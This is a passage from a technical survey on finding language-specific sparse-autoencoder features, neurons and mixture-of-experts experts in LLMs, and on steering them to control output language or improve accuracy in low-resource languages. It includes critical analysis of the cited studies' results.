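One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so activating a Spanish neuron can have side effects. A sparse autoencoder may instead provide a feature that represents only Spanish. Researchers have found such features using little text, but steering with them has had mixed results.

### Scoring features for language

In most studies, researchers use ready-made autoencoders, such as Google's Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 or Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They run the model on text in each language, encode the activations at one layer, and record how strongly or how often each feature is active.

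Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, score how monolingual a feature is by a simple difference:

ν = average strength in the target language − average strength in the other languages

A feature that averages 8.0 on Thai, 0.5 on English and 0.1 on French has a ν of 7.7 for Thai, which is 8.0 minus the average of the other two values. The team ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 FLORES sentences in each of ten languages. For most languages, one feature had a much higher ν than the rest.

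This score hardly penalises a feature that two languages share. If a feature averages 8 on Spanish and Portuguese and 0 on the other eight languages, its ν for Spanish is still 7.1. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapts LAPE, which measures how often a unit is active instead of how strongly. A feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples in at least one language. It belongs to every language in which its activation rate is at least half its highest rate, and it counts as language-specific if it belongs to only one. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed for 15 languages, and most were in the middle and late layers. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2. Features shared by nine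 or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

The same study had one language model describe each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and another predict from the description where the feature would be active. The median accuracy was about 75%, against 50% for guessing. Descriptions based on the strongest activations miss the weaker ones. For example, two Korean features are described as responding to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but a feature that is active in 98% of Korean samples must also respond to other text.

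A third method needs text in only one language. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) takes 100 sentences in the target language and generates a random token sequence of similar length for each. It keeps the features that are active in every sentence and discards those that are also active in every random sequence, since these probably respond to things like punctuation and spacing. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five features per language typically remain.

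English has the fewest of these features. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in these models. The filter may also contribute, because when a vocabulary is built largely from English text, nearly every random sequence contains English fragments. Features that respond to English would therefore look like features that respond to anything.

### Checking what the features do

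To test a feature, Deng and colleagues remove its direction from the residual stream, which they call directional ablation. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is:

x′ = x − (d · x) d

With d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), the product d · x is 7, so x′ = x − 7d = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. The operation also removes part of the contribution of any other feature whose direction overlaps with d.

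Removing the top two features for a language raised the model's loss (average NLL) much more on text in that language than on other text. In some layers, removing two French features together did more damage to French than the two separate removals combined, which is similar to how language neurons compensate for each other. Wong and colleagues also found selective damage in Llama 3.1 8B, mainly in later layers, but removing the English features had almost no effect.

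Features also seem to separate languages more cleanly than neurons do. When features chosen by the adapted LAPE method were suppressed in Llama 3.2 1B, the damage was more confined to the target language than when LAPE neurons were suppressed. Counting active features identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard classifier, while counting neurons worked poorly. But in Gemma 2, the neurons did about as well as the features. These ablation tests measure how well the model predicts text, so they do not show whether the features matter for reading comprehension or maths.

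A feature could still respond to script or to individual words, as many LAPE neurons do. Deng and colleagues tested this with sentences in one language that end in a noun from another. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more, and the feature for its own language less, when it followed Spanish words than when it appeared alone. The drop in the French feature cannot be due to script, since Spanish and French share an alphabet. The features therefore also depend on the surrounding language, at least in this small test of five sentences per language.

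### Steering with one feature or a few

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed a single feature at a single layer. They measured how much stronger each feature is in a target language than in English, using 1,000 pairs of translated sentences. While the model generates, they add this difference, Δⱼ, along the feature's direction:

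h ← h + Δⱼ · dⱼ

They tested the method on 500 English prompts with the base version of Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they gave the instruction-tuned version the same prompts, preceded by "Please generate in Chinese" or the equivalent for another language. The table also shows how close the output is in meaning to the prompt, where 1 is identical and an output in the wrong language counts as 0.

| Target | Right language: one feature | Right language: instruction | Similarity: one feature | Similarity: instruction |
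|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The paper's headline success rate is up to 90%, but its results for Chinese and Japanese are higher. These rates are somewhat optimistic, because Chou and colleagues tried the top three features at each layer and reported the best one, apparently choosing it on the same prompts they used to measure success. They also used only one wording of the instruction.

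The similarity scores reflect both how well the output kept the prompt's meaning and how often the model switched languages. Dividing them by the success rates gives about 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for the instruction, if both were scored in the same way. So when the instruction worked, the output stayed closer to the prompt than when steering worked. This may be because the instruction-tuned model sometimes translated the prompt instead of continuing it.

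Steering worked best in the middle to late layers, around layers 29 to 36 of 42 for Spanish and French. At layer 29, one attention head contributed far more than any other to the feature for the language the model was reading. Steering may work well in these later layers partly because attention has already strengthened the language signal, but this evidence is only correlational.

Steering with many features at once is harder to control. When the adapted LAPE study activated all of a language's features throughout Llama 3.2 1B, increasing the strength produced more text in the target language but also more incoherent text.

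#### Features as a switch

Deng and colleagues steer with an ordinary difference-in-means vector, but add it only at tokens where the top two features of the source language are active. With this condition, they could steer three consecutive layers, while steering without it worked best at one layer.

Averaged over nine languages, the switched version changed the language in 88.5% of continuations in Gemma 2 2B, 88.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 89.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 88.9%, 84.0% and 84.1% for the plain vector. Its average loss on text in other languages was also 0.6 to 0.8 lower than the plain vector's, because it mostly doesn't steer on such text. This is useful if steering stays on while the model handles several languages, but less so if every answer should be in the same language.

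#### Steering from monolingual text

Wong and colleagues offer the most useful comparison, because they tuned each method's layer and strength on separate data. Their steering vector is the sum of the few selected features' directions, each weighted by the feature's average strength. The model had to translate English sentences into one of 12 languages, but only the prompt for the instruction baseline named the language. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU score of those outputs, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

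| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Instruction naming the language | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| LangFIR features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Difference in means, residual stream | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Difference in means, all features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Vector switched by features | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 |

LangFIR is the best steering method on all three models, but it is only slightly better than ordinary difference in means, and a plain instruction works much better than either. The instruction fails on a second task, in which the model reads an English passage from XQuAD and has to answer in another language. With the instruction, the model nearly always answered in English, and its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, averaged 10.8. LangFIR averaged 19.4 and difference in means 18.9, although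 difference in means was ahead on Gemma 3 4B, with 21.7 against 20.0.

LangFIR's main advantage is that it needs only text in the target language, and as few as ten sentences were enough for good steering. This advantage is smaller than it seems because difference in means does not require translated sentence pairs either, and ordinary text in English or another source language is easy to find.

### Why features did badly in CLaS-Bench

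Feature steering scored only 42.3 in *CLaS-Bench*, about half the score of difference in means on the residual stream (84.5). The main problem was switching the language, which succeeded 29.5% of the time, while relevance was 74.3%. Scores also varied widely by language, with 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese and 11.3 for Vietnamese.

*CLaS-Bench* suggests reconstruction error and poor coverage of some languages in the autoencoders' training data as possible causes. It also had autoencoders for only five of the model's 32 layers.

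#### Reconstruction error

The autoencoder's errors could damage the text, but the procedure in *CLaS-Bench* adds the missing part of the activation back. Write the activation as h = W_dec · f + b + e, where f holds the feature strengths and e is the part the autoencoder misses. Adding a multiple α of the difference in feature strengths, Δ, then gives:

W_dec · (f + αΔ) + b + e = h + α · W_dec · Δ

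The error cancels out, and the result is the original activation plus a fixed vector. Reconstruction error can still make this a poor vector, however:

difference in means = W_dec · Δ + (average e in the target language − average e in the source language)

If the autoencoder misses much of what distinguishes Japanese from English, the feature vector lacks that part, while the ordinary vector keeps it. *CLaS-Bench* also sets the vector's length before decoding, so a strength of 5 may produce a smaller or larger step than the same strength applied directly in the residual stream.

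The autoencoders were designed for instruction-tuned models. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a log-scaled reconstruction error of 0.65 with its training method, compared with 5.20 for a baseline. These figures do not show how well the autoencoders reconstruct Japanese or Vietnamese, and none of the later steering studies varied reconstruction error alone.

#### Too few layers

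Having autoencoders for only five layers is unlikely to be the main cause, because difference in means worked best at layer 20, which was one of the five. Wong and colleagues had autoencoders for every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tuned the choice of layer, but difference in means over all features scored only 4.7.

#### English-heavy training data

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests the effect of training data. It trains two sets of autoencoders on Wikipedia, one on English and one on equal amounts of text in 21 languages, with everything else the same. The model receives an English sentence and an instruction in one language to translate it, and steering then pushes the output towards another language. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language, followed by spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works across scripts.

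| Model and layer | Trained on 21 languages | Trained on English only | Gemma Scope or Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4% / 24.8 | 52.2% / 24.9 | 45.0% / 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3% / 19.7 | 21.7% / 18.9 | 25.3% / 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2% / 16.1 | 62.1% / 12.2 | 0.5% / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0% / 22.5 | 60.9% / 21.0 | 0.1% / 0.0 |

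The paper concludes that multilingual training consistently improves both language control and quality. In Llama it improves quality, but the English-only autoencoders switch the language more often at both of these layers. Even the new autoencoders trained only on English produce much better translations than the public ones, so English-heavy data cannot be the main reason for the public ones' poor results here.

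The advantage of multilingual data might grow with longer training. The paper reports a training set of 2.1 billion tokens, but its settings of 30,000 steps with 4,096 tokens each come to only about 123 million. The gains could also be larger than the averages for some of the 21 languages, such as Tibetan and Maltese.

Llama Scope's near-zero spBLEU suggests that steering produced broken text, not just text in the wrong language. The study used the same steering strength for all the Llama autoencoders, which may have been far too high for this one. *Multilingual Steering by Design* instead attributes the result to English-skewed training data and the autoencoder's design, which it says leave the languages poorly separated.

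#### Too many features

LangFIR scored 23.4 with the same Llama Scope autoencoders that gave 4.7 when all features were used, which suggests that these autoencoders contain usable language features. When Wong and colleagues left out the random-token filter, the share of outputs in the right language fell by a factor of about 18. The best-supported explanation for the lower score is that a vector built from all features includes many that have little to do with language. This may also explain the result in *CLaS-Bench*, although no one has yet tried LangFIR's selection with that benchmark's autoencoders and questions.

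### Choosing the layer in advance

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a rule for choosing the layer before any steering experiments. For each language, it subtracts the average activation of all other languages from that language's own average. It then computes the correlations between the resulting vectors, and from these a score:

f = largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / sum of all its eigenvalues

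The score f is the share of the variation that lies along a single axis. The paper calls f multilinguality and 1 − f separability, and chooses layers where both are close to 0.5. It argues that steering needs both structure shared between languages, which keeps the text fluent, and differences between them, which make it possible to select a particular language.

The name "multilinguality" is misleading because a high score may mean that the languages split into two opposing groups, for example by script. With equal amounts of text per language, these vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way. If two languages had the vector v and two others had −v, f would be 1, its maximum.

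The rule may still be useful. It selects layers 14 and 23 in Gemma 2 9B and the layers around 13 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma with the new autoencoders, layer 14 was the best of the five layers tested, but layer 23 switched the language less than half as often, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. In Llama, layer 15 gave the highest translation quality on COMET, a learned measure, although layer 19 was slightly better on spBLEU. The study used the same steering strength at every layer, so some layers may have done badly only because that strength did not suit them.

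## Raising accuracy in weaker languages without training

Most models solve the same problems less often in Swahili or Bengali than in English. Several groups have tried to narrow this gap without further training by changing activations or router scores while the model runs. The methods are much the same as those for controlling the output language, but the aim is to improve accuracy, since a model that reliably writes Hindi may still reason worse in Hindi than in English.

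Chen and colleagues blocked a language's exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured both accuracy on MGSM and language consistency, a score for answering in the language of the question. The experiment shows how independent these two abilities can be.

| Language | Layers where its experts were blocked | Accuracy: before → after | Language consistency: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Last five | 88.8% → 90.4% | 86.0% → 12.4% |
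| French | Last five | 86.4% → 88.0% | 88.0% → 3.6% |
| Bengali | Last five | 84.8% → 72.4% | 97.6% → 24.8% |
| Bengali | First five | 84.8% → 53.6% | 97.6% → 99.2% |
| Swahili | First five | 54.8% → 6.8% | 90.8% → 95.6% |

The model largely stops writing German or French without its late experts for that language, but it solves as many problems as before. Without its early Swahili experts, it still writes Swahili but gets almost every problem wrong. Getting a model to answer in a language is therefore no evidence that its answers will be more accurate, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

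### Overwriting the target language's neurons

Mondal and colleagues ran such a test for language neurons, which included the ablations described earlier. For instance, they held every Hindi neuron at a fixed value while Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Nemo 12B answered questions in Hindi. The eight values they tried were zero, the neuron's mean activation on Hindi Wikipedia, and the 5th, 10th, 25th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles of its activation on the same text. The high percentiles should strengthen the language signal, and zero and the low percentiles should weaken it.

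The table gives accuracy on XNLI for four of these values.

| Model and selection method | Language | No change | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LAPE | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| Llama, LAPE | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama, LAPE | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Llama, 90th-percentile rule | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
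| Llama, 90th-percentile rule | Hindi | 75.0 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama, 90th-percentile rule | Urdu | 70.0 | 69.7 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, LAPE | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| Mistral, LAPE | Hindi | 76.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| Mistral, LAPE | Urdu | 66.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, 90th-percentile rule | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 67.4 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
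| Mistral, 90th-percentile rule | Hindi | 76.1 | 72.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| Mistral, 90th-percentile rule | Urdu | 66.8 | 65.9 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 61.6 |

In this table, 40 of the 48 scores with an intervention are lower than the original score, and only seven are higher. The largest gain is 0.6 points and the largest loss is almost 40 points.

The XQuAD results for zero and the 10th percentile appear in the section on ablation. The table below gives the results for the mean and the 90th percentile, as the percentage of exact matches with F1 in brackets.

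| Model and language | No change | LAPE: mean | LAPE: 90th percentile | 90th-percentile rule: mean | 90th-percentile rule: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 (73.5) | 40 (72.9) | 31 (69.5) | 39 (73.0) | 23 (64.9) |
| Llama, Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 40 (65.5) | 36 (65.4) | 34 (60.7) | 36 (62.8) |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 10 (62.8) | 3 (56.1) | 61 (80.7) | 56 (78.8) |
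| Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 42 (76.8) | 40 (75.0) | 11 (43.3) | 29 (63.9) |
| Mistral, Hindi | 38 (66.9) | 35 (65.9) | 37 (66.6) | 26 (54.4) | 37 (68.9) |
| Mistral, Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 24 (74.0) | 0 (61.6) | 46 (77.4) | 20 (59.8) |

The paper describes the gains for low-resource languages as less than one point. That holds for XNLI, but on XQuAD, Hindi gained two points in one setting and Vietnamese three in another. No setting helped reliably. Fixing Llama's LAPE neurons at their means raised exact matches in Hindi from 38% to 40% but cut them in Chinese from 56% to 10%.

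#### Do the neurons carry information about the task?

According to Mondal and colleagues, the losses occur because language neurons also help solve the task, so overwriting them with a constant erases information the model needs.

The F1 scores do not fit this explanation well. If the correct answer has four characters and the model writes those four plus two more, the answer is not an exact match, but its F1 is 80 out of 100 because it includes every correct character and two thirds of its characters are correct. When exact matches in Chinese fell from 56% to 10% in Llama, F1 fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. In Mistral, exact matches halved while F1 barely changed. The models apparently still found most of the answers but wrote them in a slightly different form. The damage seems to be mainly to the writing, as one would expect from neurons that control the output language.

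Zero ablation gives another reason to doubt this explanation. Zeroing the neurons chosen by the 90th-percentile rule lowers Mistral's scores little or not at all, so these neurons can hardly carry information the task requires. Yet setting the Vietnamese neurons to their mean values reduced exact matches from 39% to 11%. The LAPE neurons fit the explanation better, because zeroing them lowered XQuAD scores in every case. But the researchers did not overwrite random neurons in the same way, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to language neurons.

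Mondal and colleagues may also have set neurons to values they can never produce. They define a neuron's activation as its value after the activation function, which cannot fall below about −0.28 in these models. Yet they list 10th percentiles of about −0.68 for Llama and −1.0 for Mistral, which must come from before the function. If they inserted these values after the function, that would help explain why the 10th percentile reduced some of Mistral's XQuAD scores to 0%.

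A simpler explanation for the lack of gains is that when a model processes Hindi, its Hindi neurons are already close to their Hindi averages most of the time. Fixing them at those averages adds no new information and removes the differences between tokens.

### Pushing language neurons beyond their usual level

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tests a stronger intervention. For each LAPE neuron, the researchers averaged its activation over each FLORES sentence in the neuron's language, then fixed the activation at the highest of these averages. They did this for 18 languages in six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights.

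To check that the push affected language, they compared the probabilities of the same factual answer in two languages, before and after:

δ = log p(answer in the target language) − log p(answer in the source language)

Their Language Steering Shift score is the share of facts for which δ rises. It averaged more than 90%, but it counts any rise, however small. If δ goes from −7 to −5, the change counts as a success, although the model still assigns the source-language answer about 150 times the probability of the target-language answer. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean the model has switched languages.

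The researchers then measured accuracy on Include-lite (exam questions that draw on regional knowledge), XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) and XCOPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect). The table shows the average change in points when they amplified the neurons of the question's language, then the average change when they amplified those of other languages.

| Model | Include-lite: own / other | XWinograd: own / other | XCOPA: own / other |
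|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.16 / −0.36 | +0.17 / −3.38 | −0.04 / −1.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.26 / −0.17 | −0.03 / −7.19 | −0.22 / −5.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.25 / −1.03 | +0.15 / −3.38 | +0.07 / −1.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.87 / −0.77 | +0.29 / −5.46 | +0.13 / −2.24 |
| SeaLLMs 1.5B | +1.02 / +0.54 | −0.76 / −6.83 | −0.18 / −3.18 |
| SeaLLMs 7B | +0.38 / −0.11 | +1.27 / −6.71 | −0.44 / −5.49 |

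The 10% gain mentioned in the paper is the best result among many combinations of model, language and test. Across the six models, amplifying a language's own neurons changes accuracy by an average of +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1 points on the three tests. These changes are too small to be useful in practice, although accuracy on Include-lite improved in every model. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowers accuracy.

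The difference between the two aims is clearest in the translation results. The models translated English sentences with two prompts, one that named the target language and one that only asked for a translation into "the target language". The table shows BLEU scores for SeaLLMs 7B before and after amplification.

| Target language | Prompt does not name the language | Prompt names the language |
|---|---|---|
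| French | 0.3 → 25.0 | 30.5 → 29.1 |
| Indonesian | 0.5 → 26.9 | 30.0 → 30.6 |
| Turkish | 0.4 → 21.8 | 26.7 → 27.6 |
| Thai | 0.4 → 5.7 | 6.6 → 5.4 |
| Swahili | 0.4 → 2.0 | 3.1 → 3.0 |
| Quechua | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.6 → 0.3 |

Amplification has a very large effect when the prompt doesn't specify a language, because it determines which language the model writes. A prompt that already names the language leaves little room for improvement, and with such a prompt amplification lowered BLEU in 66 of the 96 combinations of 16 languages and six models. Amplifying the neurons can replace an instruction, but it doesn't make the model a better translator. Neither method helps much with Quechua, which the model can hardly write.

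### Steering the router towards experts for the task

Bandarkar and colleagues choose units by task instead of by language. They had found that, in the middle layers, the languages a model understands best have routing closest to English. To test whether this similarity matters, they make other languages use the experts that English uses for the same kind of problem:

1. Run the model on English maths problems and on general English text, and record how often each expert is among the top K.
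2. Subtract the second share from the first, and keep the middle-layer experts for which the difference exceeds a threshold.
3. When the model works on maths problems in another language, raise the router scores of these experts before the router makes its choice.

An expert that is active on 45% of maths tokens and 10% of general tokens has a difference of 0.35, so it passes a threshold of 0.3. The researchers used the same test for medicine, with medical instructions in English.

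Their soft intervention adds a multiple λ of the standard deviation of all the router scores for the current token:

new score = old score + λ · (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.2, and the router picks the two with the highest scores, the first and second. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.66. If the third expert is the one for maths, adding half a standard deviation raises its score to 1.43, which is not enough to select it. Adding a full standard deviation raises it to 1.76, and it replaces the second expert.

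A small push also gives more weight to an expert that the router would select anyway. If the second expert is the one for maths, adding half a standard deviation raises its score from 1.5 to 1.83 and its weight in the layer's output from about 38% to 46%. The hard intervention instead sets an expert's score to the highest score in the layer plus a tiny random number, so the router always selects it.

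The table shows the average accuracy over 10 languages other than English on MGSM and 14 on the medical questions in Global-MMLU.

| Model | Layers steered | Maths experts | MGSM | Medical experts | Global-MMLU, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% |

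All six averages rise, and Bandarkar and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant across languages. The gains in maths close about 4% to 13% of the gap to English. In Qwen3, they come from 22 of the 6,144 experts, or less than 0.4%.

Results for single languages vary more. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so each problem is worth 0.4 points, and a change of two or three points could easily be due to chance. GPT-OSS's accuracy rose by 7.6 points in German and 9.6 in Swahili (from 52.4% to 62.0%), but fell by 2.8 in Chinese. Qwen3's accuracy in Thai fell from 84.8% to 80.4%.

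The average gain for low-resource languages in GPT-OSS was 4.5 points, but this depends heavily on Swahili. Bengali and Telugu gained only 1.6 and 2.4 points, less than the average for all ten languages. The medical results are better evidence that low-resource languages benefit more, because these languages gained about twice the average in all three models.

English maths scores fell in every model, by 0.4 points in GPT-OSS and Qwen3 and by 2.4 in Phi-3.5-MoE. The first two losses are a single problem each. If the intervention simply made the models better at maths, English scores should have risen too. The lack of a gain fits the idea that the models already activate these experts enough when working in English.

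Steering could also raise MGSM scores by making the model reason in English, since a correct final number counts regardless of the language used to reach it. This is less of a concern for the medical test, because the model only has to choose an option.

#### Where steering does harm

Bandarkar and colleagues found that the choice of layers mattered far more than the steering strength. Steering layers slightly outside the middle range lowered performance significantly. In the first and last layers, activating experts that specialise in languages other than English tended to cancel the gains from the maths experts.

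The researchers first tried a milder intervention, blocking experts instead of boosting them. Blocking many of the multilingual experts in the middle layers, or the task experts in the early and late layers, did little damage. Blocking multilingual experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers, caused large losses. Blocking never improved accuracy, so they moved on to boosting.

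#### How the settings were chosen

The researchers chose the layers from their routing maps, without using test scores. But they tuned the threshold and the type of intervention for each model, and the best choice also depended on the task. Qwen3 did best with soft steering for maths and hard steering for medicine, while GPT-OSS did best with hard steering for maths and soft steering for medicine. The researchers don't describe using a separate set of questions to make these choices.

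This could account for part of the gains. If a setting with no real effect changed a tenth of the 2,500 MGSM answers at random, making some right and others wrong, average accuracy would vary by about 0.6 points from one setting to the next. The best of ten such settings would look about one point better than no steering. The gains of about 1.5 points in Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE are not much larger than that, but the 2.6 points in GPT-OSS are harder to attribute to chance.

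Most of the interventions the researchers tried made the models worse, so a randomly chosen setting is more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it. Choosing the settings on half the problems and testing the models on the other half would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Steering towards experts shared with English or Chinese

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published a related method for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also raises router scores only in the middle layers, but it looks for experts that both English and Chinese use often. One of the two languages then serves as the source, and the method changes each expert's score g as follows:

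new score = g + λ · W · |g|

W is the source language's share of the expert's use, which is at most 0.7 for the experts the method selects. The best λ was about 0.022. In the example above, with a W of 0.6, the third expert's score would rise only from 1.1 to about 1.115. Unless the model's scores are much larger than these, the method can change the router's choice only when two experts are almost tied.

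Another problem with the formula is that adding 10 to every score would make the bonus for this expert about ten times as large, even though it would leave the router's choices and weights unchanged. Bandarkar and colleagues avoid this by using the standard deviation, which stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the easiest part of PolyMath, a multilingual maths benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

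| Source language | Bengali | Swahili | French | Spanish | Japanese | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.6 | 52.8 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 80.8 |
| English | 86.4 | 60.0 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Chinese | 84.0 | 55.2 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 83.2 | 85.6 | 81.5 |

Swahili accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain from English. Without Swahili, the average gain would be 0.8 points. Swahili also gained the most from the other router method in GPT-OSS, and it gained 3.2 points in Qwen3. Together, these results make the improvement in Swahili more credible than either would alone.

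The paper also concludes that steering works best between related languages, but the table gives little support for this. German, the closest relative of English in the test, gained nothing from English but gained 0.8 points from Chinese. For Japanese, Chinese was a better source than English by 0.8 points, which is probably a difference of one or two problems.

The reported scores use the best λ, and Chen and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing it. Performance peaked at λ = 0.022 and dropped sharply above 0.026. This narrow peak is a concern because a user with a different model or task could easily miss it. The experiment does confirm that the middle layers matter, since steering the early or late ones lowered the average by 1.2 and 1.1 points, respectively.

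### Changing the default language with Neural FOXP2

Neural FOXP2, a method by Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), aims to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. They measure how strongly the model leans towards a language when the prompt doesn't specify one:

defaultness = probability of Hindi tokens − probability of English tokens

For Hindi, defaultness is the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens, averaged over the first three tokens of the answer. If these probabilities average 0.15 and 0.70, defaultness is −0.55.

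The researchers train an autoencoder for each layer and look for features that are more active on the Hindi version of a prompt than on the English version, and that raise defaultness when activated. They then find the main directions in which these features change between English and Hindi. In a band of early to middle layers, they push the features along those directions and subtract the part that pulls towards English.

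| Change to the model | Hindi defaultness | Hindi score from language identification | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Instruction to answer in Hindi | −0.23 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Random features | −0.49 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Neural FOXP2 | 0.30 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The method changes the default language far more than an instruction or a push on random features does. The results for Spanish are similar. The combined task score falls by 0.01, so this comparison shows that the method changes the language with almost no loss in task performance, but it does not support the paper's claim that the method improves translation, question answering, inference and summarisation.

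Saha and colleagues make a similar distinction in their conclusions. They recommend the method for languages that the model learned in training but seldom uses by default, and say that steering cannot make up for a language the model never learned well.

### Moving the residual stream towards English

Dense models have no router, so researchers must change the residual stream or the neurons. Bandarkar and colleagues cite four papers from 2025 in which steering internal representations improved multilingual performance. Two steered towards representations that languages share (Mahmoud et al.; Lu et al.), and two steered away from language-specific ones (Zheng Wei Lim et al.; Weixiang Zhao et al.).

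A simplified example shows how two such changes differ. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for content and the second for language. The second number averages 2 on Hindi text and −2 on English text, and the activation for one Hindi sentence is (3, 2).

- To move it towards English, one adds the English average minus the Hindi average, here (0, −4). The result is (3, −2).
- To remove the language-specific part, one subtracts the component along the language direction, as in directional ablation. The result is (3, 0).

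In both cases the content stays at 3, and later layers receive input closer to what an English sentence would produce. If those layers learned to solve problems mainly from English text, they may do better. In a real model the directions for content and language overlap, so either change can also remove some of the content.

Moving activations towards English may raise accuracy but also make the model answer in English, because the vector added is the same difference in means that causes that switch. A user who needs an answer in Hindi may then get a correct one in the wrong language. Tests of these methods should report both accuracy and output language, as Chen and colleagues did when they blocked experts.

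### What the helpful interventions have in common

The most informative comparison is within Bandarkar and colleagues' study, where the models and tests stay the same. Boosting experts for maths or medicine in the middle layers raised accuracy, while boosting experts for languages other than English, or steering outside the middle layers, lowered it. Success therefore depends on whether the intervention reaches units that do the task and that languages can share, not just on whether the model is mixture-of-experts or dense.

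Language neurons are poor targets by this standard. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of them are in the second half of the model, where they help produce text in a particular language. When the amplification study steered Gemma 2 2B one layer at a time, the language shifted most at layer 19 of 26 and least at layer 10. Changing these neurons can make the model write Hindi, but the shared computation it needs to solve the problem happens mostly elsewhere.

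The way the model is changed may matter too. An expert that is forced to run still computes its output from the current token, whereas a neuron held at a constant no longer responds to the token. This could explain why forcing experts to run helped GPT-OSS, while fixing neurons at their averages did little for Llama and Mistral. To test this separately from the choice of units, researchers could find the neurons that a dense model uses for maths in English and slightly raise their activations in the middle layers when the model answers in Hindi.

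Even the successful methods only redirect abilities that the model already has. Phi-3.5-MoE solved 4.0% of the maths problems in Telugu before steering and 4.4% after, a gain of one problem out of 250. A model that knows so little of a language needs training to improve in it.

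## Choosing which weights to train for a language

Training can teach a model a language it barely knows, but updating every weight takes a lot of compute and can damage abilities the model already has. Researchers have used activation measurements in three ways to choose what to train. They train only the neurons tied to the target language, train the model until its activations in that language match those in English, or add new experts in the layers with the most language neurons.

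### Training only the language neurons

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W. Mondal and colleagues restrict this update to selected neurons by multiplying it, entry by entry, by a mask M:

W′ = W + M ⊗ (BA)

The mask is 1 for the weights of a selected neuron and 0 for all others. Suppose a layer has three neurons with two weights each, and without the mask, training would change these weights by (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). If the mask selects only the second neuron, its weights change by 0.2 and 0.4, and the other neurons' weights stay the same.

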